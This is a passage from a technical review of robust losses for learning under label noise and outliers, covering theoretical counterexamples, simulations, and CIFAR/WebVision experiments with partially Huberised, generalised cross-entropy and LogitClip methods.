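Flipping labels at rate η multiplies this average by 1 − 2η without changing its direction. On the four examples, the average points along (1 + 3γ, 3γ), so a exceeds b and the penalisers are classified correctly for every γ and every flip rate below 1/2. The classifier labels a new input by comparing its similarity to the average positive training example with its similarity to the average negative one.

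A strong penalty gives other losses the same property. If all inputs have length at most R and λ is at least R², the fitted margins never exceed 1. The hinge loss is then linear over the range of fitted margins, so its fit is the same as the unhinged fit. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, as λ grows, the direction of the fit approaches the unhinged one for every twice-differentiable convex potential. In the example with γ = 0.05 and 10% flips, the logistic fit classifies everything correctly once λ exceeds about 0.001.

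### The price of a straight line

A loss that predicts the same classes with and without label flips is of little use if those classes are wrong. Long and Servedio show that the unhinged loss can fail this way on another separable data set, again with only positive labels. A quarter of the weight is on (1, 0), a quarter on (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half on (γ, −2γ). For γ = 0.05, the average of yx is (0.288, 0.200), which gives the last input a prediction of −0.006. The unhinged fit therefore misclassifies half the data by weight even without flips. Increasing a margin lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not the example is already classified correctly, so the fit favors the first two groups at the expense of the third.

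The squared loss (1 − m)² shows that resisting random flips has little to do with the size of the slope. Its slope is unbounded, yet van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof that flips do not change the classes that a linear least-squares fit assigns. The least-squares weights are a matrix that depends only on the inputs, multiplied by the average of yx, so flips multiply every prediction by 1 − 2η. On the four examples with γ = 0.05, however, least squares gives the penalisers a prediction of −0.05 on clean labels, so it misclassifies them even without flips.

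### Losses that level off

A nonconvex loss can satisfy the symmetry condition and stay above zero. An example is 1 − P, where P = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability that the model gives to the observed label. Flipping the label turns P into 1 − P, so the losses for the two labels add up to 1. As predictions become more badly wrong, this loss approaches 1 and its slope approaches zero.

Menon and colleagues construct a compromise between this loss and the logistic loss. The logistic loss is −log P, whose slope in P is −1/P. Capping that slope at τ, with τ > 1, gives the partially Huberised loss

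- −log P if P > 1/τ
- −τP + log τ + 1 if P ≤ 1/τ.

For confident mistakes, the partially Huberised loss is a multiple of 1 − P plus a constant, and it never exceeds log τ + 1. It is bounded because partial Huberisation caps the slope with respect to the probability, which levels off as the margin falls. Ordinary Huberisation caps the slope with respect to the margin, but the loss still grows without bound. The partially Huberised loss is also Lipschitz in the prediction, with L = 1 − 1/τ for τ ≥ 2.

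They prove that the best model for clean labels has an excess risk of at most a constant C on noisy labels. The bound holds because loss(m) + loss(−m), although no longer constant, stays within a fixed range. For τ = 2, the sum lies between 1.39 and 1.69, so the excess noisy risk is at most 0.31η. This bound alone does not guarantee correct classes. At η = 0.45, a separating model with very large margins has a noisy risk of 0.76, while predicting zero everywhere gives 0.69.

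The best margin gives a sharper test. For the partially Huberised loss, an example's expected noisy loss keeps falling as its margin grows if

η ≤ 1/(1 + τ),

or one third for τ = 2. Below that rate, the best margin is infinite for every example, as it is on clean labels. Scaling up any separating weight vector brings all the examples towards it together, so the conflict between them disappears. Above that rate it returns. With τ = 2, γ = 0.05 and 45% flips, the best margin is 0.45, and the linear model with the lowest expected loss on the four exact points gives the penalisers a prediction of −0.016.

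Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − P^α)/α with α between 0 and 1, approaches the logistic loss as α falls to zero and equals 1 − P at α = 1. Its best margin is log((1 − η)/η)/(1 − α), finite for every α below 1. With α = 0.7 and 10% flips, this margin is 7.3. But because the loss is bounded, raising the large-margin example's prediction from 7.3 to infinity adds only 0.0003 to its expected loss. The model can therefore scale up its weights until the puller and the penalisers also reach 7.3, whatever the value of γ.

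| Loss | Upper limit of the loss | Size of slope at m = −5 | Best margin with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | none | 0.993 | 2.2 |
| Unhinged | none | 1 | infinite |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 10 | 3.30 | 0.066 | 2.2 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | 1.69 | 0.013 | infinite |
| Generalised cross-entropy, α = 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.030 | 7.3 |
| 1 − P | 1 | 0.007 | infinite |

Non-convex losses can also fail under random label flips. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested two earlier ones, t-logistic loss and TangentBoost loss, on the four examples with γ = 1/60 and 30% flips. They searched a fine grid of weight vectors and then ran an optimiser from 100 random starting points. For both losses, the best classifier they found misclassified the penalisers. The slope of t-logistic loss falls to zero for bad mistakes, but too slowly to keep the loss bounded. TangentBoost loss is bounded but lowest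 at a margin of 0.55, so even on clean labels it penalises a linear model for giving some examples much larger margins than others.

### What levelling off costs

Tukey's biweight, a loss for regression, shows both of the main costs in the clerk's example. For a cutoff k, it equals

(k²/6)(1 − (1 − (r/k)²)³)

when |r| ≤ k, and k²/6 for all larger residuals. Beyond the cutoff an observation has no pull at all. For the entries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500 with k = 7, the best constant is 2.5, the centre of the four correct entries. The Huber loss with δ = 1 gave 3, because the 500 still pulled on the fit.

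However, 500 is also a local minimum, because there the bad entry has a residual of zero and the four correct ones have no influence. The total loss is 33 at 500 and 11 at 2.5, so 2.5 is better, but a procedure that starts near 500 will not find it. A procedure that starts from the mean, 102, will not move, because every residual is larger than 7 and so every slope is zero.

In classification, the slopes of levelling-off losses shrink gradually, but the same problem remains because a flipped label and a correct label that the model has not yet learned can produce the same loss. At a margin of −5, the slope of the loss 1 − P is less than a hundredth as steep as that of the logistic loss. With many classes, this affects the start of training. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes has P = 0.01 for every example. The slope with respect to the correct class's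 score then has magnitude 0.99 for the multiclass logistic loss and 0.0099 for 1 − P.

Menon and colleagues therefore describe τ as a trade-off between resistance to flips and informative gradients. A large τ keeps the logistic loss's strong gradients over most of the range and suits data with few flips. A τ close to 1 resists more flips but makes training slower and harder. Their guarantee covers only flips that are equally likely for every example. If errors are more common for some inputs or classes, the corresponding results for symmetric losses require stronger assumptions about the data.

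### Whether to blame the linear model

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the loss is not to blame. The logistic loss is a proper loss, meaning that the best prediction corresponds to the true probability of each label. With 10% flips that probability is 0.9 for all four examples, and a model that predicts 0.9 everywhere classifies them all correctly. It is therefore surprising that the fitted model does no better than a coin toss. They first check whether the failure arises because the loss treats the two labels symmetrically, and prove that asymmetric proper losses also fail on similar data. With enough flips, some asymmetric losses even do worse than chance.

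They then keep the convex loss and boosting procedure but change the model. Their algorithm, ModaBoost, can fit linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, among others. It fails on the four examples with a linear model but succeeds in one step with a decision tree, because a tree that has not yet split its data predicts the same probability, 0.9, for every input.

That is not a very demanding test, since an offset would pass it in the same way. The version with mirrored negative examples is a better test, and a tree passes it with one split on the sign of the first coordinate. More generally, if a share s of the clean labels in a leaf is positive, flips change the share to η + (1 − 2η)s. This is above 1/2 exactly when s is, so with a symmetric loss no leaf changes its class.

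The best-margin calculation supports this argument. The best margin is log((1 − η)/η) for all four examples, and the fit fails because a linear model cannot give all of them that margin. A model that can choose each prediction separately does not have this problem. Van Rooyen and colleagues had already proved that when predictions are unrestricted, flips do not change the best classes under any loss whose best prediction has the correct sign. Long and Servedio had themselves noted, similarly, that a richer model can give all errors an equally low loss by making every prediction with the same low confidence.

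But the calculation also shows that the loss matters. On the same four points, with the same linear model, the unhinged loss and generalised cross-entropy succeed where the logistic loss fails. The failure comes from combining the logistic loss with a linear model, and changing either can remove it. Mansour and colleagues concede that anyone who wants to keep a linear model because it is simple or easy to interpret may have to change the loss and perhaps give up convexity.

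A richer model can also fail, because it can fit the flipped labels. The best margin comes from averaging over correct and flipped copies of the same input. Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover the whole domain, so that these copies are available, but real inputs rarely repeat. If each input occurs once, a model that can choose every prediction separately has nothing to average, and under the logistic loss it does best on the training data by fitting the flipped labels too. A classifier that gives each new input the label of its nearest training example then repeats the flips. If 10% of the labels are flipped, it is wrong on about 10% of new inputs, even where the classes are perfectly separated.

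## Simulations with planted outliers

The theorems above have unspecified constants, and most describe the worst case. In a simulation, the experimenters generate the data, so they know the true model and can measure the error of a fit directly. They also choose the type of corruption, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

### Error and the share of corrupted labels

Chinot tested whether the error of Huber regression grows linearly with the share of corrupted labels. The data consisted of 1,000 examples with 50 standard Gaussian inputs, and the noise was normal, Student's t with two degrees of freedom, or Cauchy. The outliers had errors of up to 100,000, and the Huber threshold was 1. Chinot reports that the regression's error was proportional to the share of outliers for all three kinds of noise.

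This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it. The bound is of order √(p/N) + |O|/N, and √(50/1000) is 0.22, so the corruption term is smaller than the first term until 22% of the labels are corrupted. The outliers are also unrelated to the inputs, which makes them much less harmful than the ones the theorem allows. With standard normal noise, the large-sample variance formula for M-estimates gives an error of about 0.24 on clean data, 0.27 with 10% outliers and 0.32 with 20%. All of that increase is sampling error, which would shrink with more data, unlike the theorem's corruption term.

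In a second run, Chinot used 1,000 inputs, 50 of which had nonzero weights, and added a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The error again grew in proportion to the share of outliers. Here √(s log p/N) is 0.59, so the corruption term would not dominate even with half of the labels corrupted. Chinot notes that the errors may be large because the penalty coefficient, 0.001, was not tuned.

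### The size of the outliers

In *Supplementary Material to “Estimation Bounds and Sharp Oracle Inequalities”*, Alquier, Cottet and Lecué (2017) varied the size of the outliers instead. They generated 200 by 200 tables of rank 3, observed 20% of the entries with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5, and shifted a tenth of the observed entries up or down by a fixed amount between 0 and 30. They estimated the whole table with the squared or the absolute loss, plus a penalty that favours low rank.

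The squared loss was more accurate than the absolute loss when the shifts were small. As the shifts grew, its error rose until its best result came from predicting zero everywhere, which has an average absolute error of about 1.27. The error of the absolute loss stopped changing once the shifts were moderately large, as expected, because labels shifted that far affect the fit only through which side of it they lie on. With shifts of size 10, the squared loss failed completely once more than 20% of the entries were outliers, while the absolute loss still worked.

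With Student noise and no planted outliers, the absolute loss did better than the squared loss at one or two degrees of freedom, where the tails are very heavy, and worse at higher degrees of freedom.

They also planted outliers in real data by changing 20% of the five-star ratings in the MovieLens film data to one star. The average absolute error on held-out ratings rose from 0.75 to 0.84 with the squared loss, but only from 0.75 to 0.78 with the absolute loss.

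### Hinge and logistic losses with flipped labels

For matrices of likes and dislikes, Alquier and colleagues compared the hinge and logistic losses under two kinds of label error. One reverses 10% of the labels at random. The other adds logistic noise to the true entry before taking its sign. In half the experiments, the true entries are 1 or −1 and form a low-rank matrix. In the other half, they come from a low-rank Gaussian matrix, whose matrix of signs usually has a higher rank. The table gives the percentage of entries misclassified.

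| True matrix | Label errors | Hinge, rank 3 | Logistic, rank 3 | Hinge, rank 5 | Logistic, rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 or −1 | 10% flips | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Entries 1 or −1 | logistic noise | 14.5 | 17.3 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| Gaussian | 10% flips | 10.9 | 10.7 | 19.3 | 18.3 |
| Gaussian | logistic noise | 21.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 22.1 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a one-point gap means little by itself. But the hinge loss has the lower error in every comparison in the top two rows, and the logistic loss does in every comparison in the bottom two. Both losses have L = 1, so the difference comes from whether the matrix of signs or the matrix of underlying values has low rank.

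When every true entry is 1 or −1, logistic noise flips entries at random at a rate of 27%, so the top two rows compare two flip rates. Alquier and colleagues also varied the flip rate from 0 to 40% on matrices of this kind, and the hinge loss always had a lower error than the logistic loss.

Flipping 10% of the labels does so little harm because multiplying the true matrix by 2.20 gives every entry the best logistic margin without changing the rank. The linear classifier in Long and Servedio's example could not give all four points the best margin at once.

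### Long and Servedio's points in a finite sample

Menon and colleagues ran an experiment on those points, setting γ = 1/24 and adding a mirror image of each point with the opposite label. They replaced every point with a small Gaussian cloud, drew 1,000 examples, flipped 45% of the labels and fitted a linear classifier. They measured its accuracy on 500 clean examples and repeated the procedure 500 times. Accuracy was poor with the logistic and Huberised losses, while the partially Huberised loss with τ = 2 often separated the classes almost perfectly.

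The result is unclear because Menon and colleagues report a slope cap of 1 for the Huberised loss. The logistic loss never reaches that slope, so the two losses are identical at that setting. It is also surprising that the partially Huberised loss succeeds, because with 45% of labels flipped, its best linear fit to the exact points misclassifies the penalisers too. Its better accuracy must therefore depend on something else, such as the width of the clouds, the particular samples or the fitting procedure.

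Chance strongly affects the results at this sample size. On the exact points, the logistic fit gives the penalisers an expected prediction of −0.012, with a standard error of about 0.025, so it would classify them correctly by luck in roughly three trials out of ten. With 100,000 examples, the standard error would fall to 0.0025, and the fit would almost never classify them correctly.

### Outliers with extreme inputs

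In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, the input is a single number and the model is a slope θ with no offset. The 10,000 inliers are separable, with positive examples centred on 1 and negative examples on −1. The 50 outliers lie near −200 with positive labels or near 200 with negative labels. On the inliers alone, the logistic loss keeps falling as θ grows, so the best θ is infinite. Adding the outliers moves the best θ to 0, where the model does not classify the inputs at all.

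The optimum is θ = 0 because the two groups balance. At θ = 0 the loss has a slope of magnitude 0.5 on every example, so the inliers pull θ up with a total force of 10,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 5,000, and the outliers pull it down with a total force of 50 × 200 × 0.5 = 5,000. A cap on the slope affects both groups equally, so it leaves the balance unchanged.

Accuracy on the inliers therefore depends heavily on whether there are fewer than 50 outliers. If every inlier were exactly at 1 or −1, the best θ would be 1.39 with 10 outliers and about 0.0002 with 49. Both values are positive, so both classify every inlier correctly. With 51 outliers, the best θ would be slightly negative and would misclassify every inlier.

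The outliers have little effect on the partially Huberised loss with τ = 2. The loss on each example never exceeds 1.69, so the 50 outliers can add at most 85 to the total. The inliers' total loss is 6,931 at θ = 0, so fitting them reduces the total far more than fitting the outliers could.

Chinot and colleagues planted similar outliers in logistic regression with 50 inputs and 1,000 examples. The clean inputs followed a Student distribution with five degrees of freedom. The outliers had log-normal inputs and labels opposite to the true model's predictions. Ordinary logistic regression performed poorly with a single outlier, while minmax median-of-means still performed reasonably well with 50, or 5% of the data.

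This does not contradict the guarantee for corrupted labels, because the inputs are corrupted too. A clean input has a length of about 9. An outlier's input is usually longer than 100 if the second log-normal parameter, 5, is the variance of the logarithm, and far longer if it is the standard deviation. Reversing the label of a clean example would do much less damage because its input is much shorter.

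When 5% of the examples are outliers, a random block can contain at most 13 examples if more than half of the blocks are to be free of outliers. This is far fewer than the 50 weights to be estimated, but the algorithm still works because it redraws the blocks at every step. Cross-validation determines the number of blocks.

The same algorithm can identify outliers. Chinot and colleagues generated 100 examples with 10 inputs each, including three outliers whose inputs all equaled 10 and whose labels were reversed. They ran the algorithm for 5,000 steps and counted how often each example fell in the median block during the last 4,000, and the count was zero for all three outliers.

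### When a tuned Huber loss beats a tuned squared loss

So far the squared loss has done worse whenever the outliers were large. In practice, however, it is used with a penalty that can be tuned to limit the damage. Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023) compared the two losses using both theory and simulation in *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance*. As the number of examples and the number of inputs grow together at a fixed ratio, the errors approach exact values, which they found by solving six equations. Simulations with 200 inputs, averaged over 1,000 data sets, agree with these values.

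The inputs are Gaussian and the true predictions have variance 1. A clean label is the true prediction plus normal noise. In the main case, an outlier's label is noise unrelated to the input, with its own variance. Vilucchio and colleagues tune the penalty weight for both losses, and also the threshold for the Huber loss.

For a range of settings, the best Huber threshold is infinite, so the tuned Huber loss is the squared loss. With 30% outliers and ten examples per input, this happens whenever the outliers are less noisy than the clean labels. The Huber loss has an advantage when the outliers are very noisy and neither very rare nor dominant. If they are rare but very noisy, the advantage disappears with more examples per input.

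That comparison measures error on new data that also contain outliers. If 30% of labels are pure noise, the best linear predictor of a new label is 0.7 times the true predictor. The squared loss converges to this predictor, whereas the Huber loss needs extra shrinkage to reach it. More data therefore help reduce the squared loss's disadvantage.

On clean test data, the Huber loss does better. Take 30% outliers with noise variance 5 and clean labels with noise variance 1. With unlimited examples per input, the equations of Vilucchio and colleagues give these limits:

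| Loss | Fitted weights relative to the true ones | Mean squared error on clean predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Huber, threshold near zero | 0.85 | 0.024 |

If the noise variance of the outliers rises to 100, the squared loss still gives 0.70, but the Huber fit improves to 0.96. Larger outliers do less harm to the Huber fit because a slight change in the fit rarely moves them from one side of it to the other.

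In this limit, the Huber loss does better than the squared loss exactly when the outliers have larger residuals than the clean labels. At the squared-loss fit, the variance of the clean residuals is 1 + 0.3² = 1.09, and that of the outlier residuals is the outliers' noise variance plus 0.7² = 0.49. The Huber loss is therefore better if the outliers' noise variance exceeds 0.6. Below that, it would cut off more of the clean labels than of the outliers.

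Both losses find the correct direction of the weights, but the outliers shrink their length, however much data there is. A penalty can only shrink it further. Vilucchio and colleagues show that rescaling the fit corrects the length, but choosing the scale requires clean validation data or knowledge of the true length. They repeated the comparison with inputs derived from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and labels generated by the same outlier model. The Huber loss again reduced to the squared loss when the outliers had little noise.

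### Dropping examples with high losses

A fitting procedure can also avoid outliers without changing the loss. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* studies a method that draws k examples at each step, computes their losses under the current model and keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses. It then takes a gradient step on one of these, picked at random. With q = 1 the method is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and with q = 1/k it always uses the drawn example with the lowest loss.

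If there are s outliers, the main convergence theorem requires both qk and k − qk to exceed s, so the sample at each step must contain more than 2s examples. The theorem also assumes that every clean example has zero loss under the true model, which rules out noisy regression and logistic regression.

For smaller samples, the paper bounds the probability of choosing an outlier, provided that every clean example has a lower loss than every corrupted one. With k = 20 and 90% clean data, the bound is 0.0017 for q = 0.5 and 0.67 for q = 0.8. A smaller q is safer but favours examples that the model already fits well, from which it learns little.

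The first experiments use 200 points on a cubic curve. A random share of them receives normal errors with standard deviation 10, while the curve ranges only from about −4 to 2. Later experiments use penalised logistic and hinge losses with randomly flipped labels. Across the experiments, intermediate values of q often did better than either extreme. The lowest-loss rule often stalled because it kept selecting examples whose gradients were already close to zero.

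The best q was often close to the share of clean data. The main comparisons set q to exactly that share, which a user would not normally know. When the method screens the whole data set, this choice makes k − qk equal to s, a case just outside the theorem's conditions.

Long and Servedio's four points show why filtering can help with flipped labels. With γ = 0.05, 10% flips and q = 0.9, the logistic fit misclassifies the penalisers. A filter that starts from this fit discards all the flipped copies of the large-margin example and the puller, but also some correct copies of the penalisers. Training on the remaining data initially raises the first weight about four times as fast as the second, which moves the penalisers towards the correct side. Once all four points are on the correct side, every flipped copy has a higher loss than every correct one, and the filter removes exactly the flipped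 copies.

### The choice of outliers

The results from Chinot's design change if the outliers depend on the inputs. Suppose the noise is standard normal and a random 10% of the labels are extremely high when the first input is positive and extremely low when it is negative. The table gives approximate errors for the Huber fit with 50 inputs.

| Outliers | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.024 |
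| 10%, unrelated to the inputs | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 10%, following the first input | 0.31 | 0.13 |

With 1,000 examples, the two kinds of outlier look almost equally harmless. With 100,000, the first kind barely affects the fit, while the second causes an error about five times as large. Only the second kind produces the lasting error that the theorem describes, and a simulation with unrelated outliers would not show it at any sample size. A fit ruined by a planted outlier proves that the method can fail, but good results with one kind of outlier do not rule out failure with another.

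## Neural networks trained on corrupted labels

Most image classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, the multiclass version of the logistic loss. The network gives each class a score, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is −log P, where P is the probability of the labelled class. The slope of the loss has size 1 − P with respect to the labelled class's score, and with respect to any other class's score it equals that class's probability. These slopes never exceed 1 in size, so cross-entropy is Lipschitz in each score, just as the logistic loss is in the margin.

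The guarantees for linear models still do not carry over to neural networks. An example's gradient is the slope of the loss times the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights, which in a network depends on the weights as well as the input. For example, the output gradient of the network f(x) = uvx at x = 1 is (v, u), which has length about 1.4 when both weights are 1 and about 14 when both are 10. The objective is also no longer convex in the weights, so the bound 2LR/(λn) on the effect of one example, which relies on convexity, does not apply.

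Chinot's theorem on corrupted labels has a different problem. The contraction principle removes the labels from the bound but leaves a term that measures how well the models can match random signs. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that a large network can easily fit randomly assigned labels. If a network can match every pattern of signs with predictions of 1 and −1, the term equals 1, compared with √(p/N) for a linear model. The term stays at 1 as long as the network can memorise the data set, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

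### What memorising the labels costs

In *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small, in colour and sorted into ten classes. They replaced some of the training labels with random wrong classes and tested the network on clean labels after 120 epochs (passes through the training data).

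| Labels flipped | Labels still correct | Test accuracy with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 19.0% |

When labels are flipped, the accuracy is close to the share of correct labels, as it would be for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image.

The correct labels can still be recovered from such data. With 60% of labels flipped, an image keeps its correct label with probability 0.4 and gets each wrong label with probability 0.067. The correct class is therefore six times as likely as any other, and a model that averaged over similar images would find it.

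### The 2020 experiments and their replication

Menon and colleagues tested several losses on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. With 60% of the training labels flipped, cross-entropy reached 40.6% accuracy, and clipping each batch's gradient to a maximum length of 0.1 raised this only to 44.2%. The linear loss, 1 − P, where P is the probability the network assigns to the given label, reached 69.3%. The partially Huberised loss with τ = 2, which is linear in P only when P is at most 1/2, reached 72.2%.

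The linear loss did badly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its accuracy there was 12.1% even with clean labels, against 66.6% for cross-entropy.

In *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (2021), Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy rebuilt all the experiments. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with the original ones, in per cent.

| Loss | Clean, original | Clean, replication | 60% flips, original | 60% flips, replication |
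|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.4 | 95.8 | 40.6 | 44.0 |
| Cross-entropy, clipped gradients | 88.3 | 89.3 | 44.2 | 67.6 |
| Linear, 1 − P | 91.3 | 94.1 | 69.3 | 58.6 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, α = 0.7 | 91.7 | 95.3 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 72.2 | 73.2 |

The replication also found an advantage for the partially Huberised loss on CIFAR-10, but gradient clipping came second instead of failing. Clipping a batch gradient shortens the step without changing its direction, so a wrong label still makes up the same proportion of the step. The improvement must therefore come from how the network trains. Shorter steps may give it less time to memorise wrong labels, which would also explain the lower accuracy on clean data, but neither experiment tested this.

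On the MNIST handwritten digits with 60% label flips, the original accuracies were 91.1% for cross-entropy and 9.6% for the linear loss, which is no better than guessing. Mizrahi and colleagues obtained 98.0% and 97.6%, so the two losses differed little in their experiments on MNIST.

They suggest that their version of ResNet-50 may have had more parameters than the original, but they did not vary its size. The two groups also used different software. The choice of which labels to flip mattered little, since results with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 43.2% to 44.1% across four random selections.

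The replication also resolves a puzzle about the experiment on Long and Servedio's points, for which Menon and colleagues had misreported the thresholds. The threshold for the partially Huberised loss was 1.36, not 2. By the best-margin calculation, that loss tolerates flip rates up to 1/(1 + 1.36), or 42%. Mizrahi and colleagues could not match the original figure with 45% of labels flipped. At 20%, the partially Huberised loss always separated the classes, while the logistic and Huberised losses did no better than chance.

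### Slow starts with many classes

When there are many classes, an untrained network gives every label a low probability, and losses that level off have little slope at low probabilities. The second column below gives each loss's slope with respect to the labelled class's score when 100 classes are equally likely. The CIFAR-100 accuracies come from Mizrahi and colleagues.

| Loss | Slope at P = 0.01 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 60% flips |
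|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 75.4% | 26.7% |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 50 | 0.50 | 75.4% | 26.9% |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 10 | 0.099 | 60.6% | 24.3% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, α = 0.7 | 0.039 | 73.3% | 40.3% |
| Linear, 1 − P | 0.0099 | 13.7% | 3.9% |

At the start of training, the linear loss has a hundredth of the slope of cross-entropy, and the network barely learns. With τ = 10, the partially Huberised loss does worse than cross-entropy at every flip rate, whereas Menon and colleagues found that it did much better than cross-entropy when labels were flipped. Raising τ to 50 restores the clean accuracy but gives almost no protection when 60% of labels are flipped.

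A weak initial slope cannot be the whole explanation, because networks learn much better with generalised cross-entropy than with the partially Huberised loss with τ = 10, even though generalised cross-entropy starts with a weaker slope. But generalised cross-entropy has the steeper slope when P falls below about 0.0005, which may help the network learn correct labels to which it assigns almost no probability.

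### Clipping the scores

*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduces LogitClip, which bounds the loss without changing its formula. LogitClip rescales the model's vector of class scores whenever its length exceeds a threshold, preserving the vector's direction and the predicted class. If clipping keeps ten scores between −1 and 1, cross-entropy stays between about 0.8 and 4.2. It cannot reach zero because no class can have a probability above about 0.45.

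LogitClip is another way to make a loss level off. Once the score vector is longer than the threshold, the loss depends only on the vector's direction. A fixed change in the raw scores rotates a long vector less than a short one, so the slope of the loss falls as the scores grow.

Wei and colleagues tested LogitClip on CIFAR-10 with input-dependent label errors, which a program places according to another network's mistakes. With 40% of the labels wrong, they report that LogitClip raised the accuracy of cross-entropy from 68.36% to 86.60%. (Their results table has 68.26% and 86.74%.) They also added it to ten other losses, including a multiple of 1 − P, whose accuracy rose from 53.9% to 87.8%. All eleven losses reached accuracies between 86.7% and 88.1% with LogitClip, so the choice of loss then made little difference.

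Later comparisons found smaller gains at the same error rate.

| Experiment | Network | Cross-entropy | With LogitClip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | WRN-40-2 | 68.3% | 86.7% |
| Wei and colleagues | DenseNet | 62.3% | 84.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 58.0% | 76.5% |
| Wei and colleagues | SqueezeNet | 75.4% | 76.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | eight-layer network | 57.3% | 67.8% |
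| Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 60.4% | 61.2% |

Tuning probably explains part of the difference. Ye and colleagues chose LogitClip's clipping threshold on data with 50% random label flips, then used it for every kind of label error. With 50% random flips, LogitClip raised accuracy from 51.6% to 79.3%.

SqueezeNet is designed to have few parameters. With input-dependent errors, it had the highest accuracy of the six networks under plain cross-entropy and gained little from clipping, as one would expect if a smaller network memorised fewer wrong labels. But with 50% random flips, its accuracy was almost the same as ResNet-34's (54.7% against 54.5%). The networks differ in much more than size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

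### Moving the threshold during training

A fixed τ has to suit both the start of training, when correct labels also have low probabilities, and the end, when most low-probability labels are wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore adjust τ as the network learns. Every 32 steps, their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the cross-entropy values of the latest 4,096 examples. It treats the group with the lower losses as clean and the other as corrupted, then sets τ so that the average gradient with respect to the label's probability is larger for the corrupted group than for the clean group by a chosen factor.

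They compared this with simpler rules on CIFAR-10. For the column on similar classes, they changed 40% of the labels in five of the ten classes to a similar class, such as cat to dog. The last column uses labels from human annotators.

| Rule for τ | 50% flips | 80% flips | Similar classes | Input-dependent | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 51.6% | 36.0% | 76.2% | 60.4% | 64.4% |
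| Fixed at 2 | 84.6% | 34.2% | 59.0% | 44.2% | 79.8% |
| Moved gradually towards 1 | 85.0% | 21.3% | 81.3% | 73.1% | 82.2% |
| Estimated during training | 85.2% | 43.8% | 81.5% | 78.3% | 81.5% |

The network and data are the same within each column, so the last three rows differ only in the timing of the levelling off. With 50% random flips, timing makes almost no difference. With errors between similar classes, the fixed threshold does much worse than plain cross-entropy, while both moving thresholds do better. The gradual rule is the best of the four methods on human labels, although it is not designed to identify wrong labels.

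A bounded slope cannot explain these differences. Cross-entropy has a slope of at most 1 in each score. The partially Huberised loss with τ = 2 has a slope of at most 0.5, but it performs better than cross-entropy in some columns and worse in others.

Ye and colleagues warn that the method's two normal distributions may fit the losses poorly when the label errors are complex or very common, which makes the estimated threshold unreliable.

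### Stopping early

Networks tend to learn the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later, so stopping training early can also help. Wei and colleagues report both the best accuracy during training and the final accuracy on WebVision, a collection of web images whose labels come from the search queries that found them. They trained on 50 of its classes and tested on clean images of the same classes from ImageNet.

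| Training | Best epoch | Average of last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 57.3% | 53.3% |
| Partially Huberised | 61.6% | 59.8% |
| Cross-entropy with LogitClip | 65.1% | 63.8% |

For cross-entropy, stopping at the best epoch adds 1.8 points. LogitClip adds 2.5 points at the best epoch and 2.9 at the end of training, so its benefit is mostly separate from that of early stopping. Best-epoch results also overstate performance, because the epoch is chosen using the clean test images.

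A network trained with a loss that levels off can still memorise wrong labels. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, plot accuracy during training on CIFAR-100 for generalised cross-entropy and a more recent loss. With both losses, accuracy rises quickly at first, then stalls or declines under several kinds of label error. The theorems about such losses concern the minimum of the expected loss, so they do not rule out a network fitting the wrong labels when it is trained for long enough on a finite data set.

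### Losses from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues measure the slope of a loss with respect to the probability P instead of the score. They define the variation ratio as the steepest slope divided by the shallowest. This ratio is infinite for cross-entropy, whose slope is −1/P, 1 for the linear loss, and τ for the partially Huberised loss.

They prove that the best prediction gives the correct class a probability of 1 if the ratio is no larger than

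(probability of the correct label)/(probability of the commonest wrong label).

With ten classes and 80% of labels flipped at random, the limit is 0.2/(0.8/9) = 2.25. For two classes and a partially Huberised loss, the condition is η ≤ 1/(1 + τ), which is also the condition from the best margin.

One of their losses is −log(P + a), with a positive constant a. Unlike cross-entropy, its slope in P stays finite as P falls to zero, and its variation ratio is (1 + a)/a, or 1.2 for a = 5. They compared it with cross-entropy after training all the networks to the last epoch.

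| Random flips | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, −log(P + a) | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, −log(P + a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
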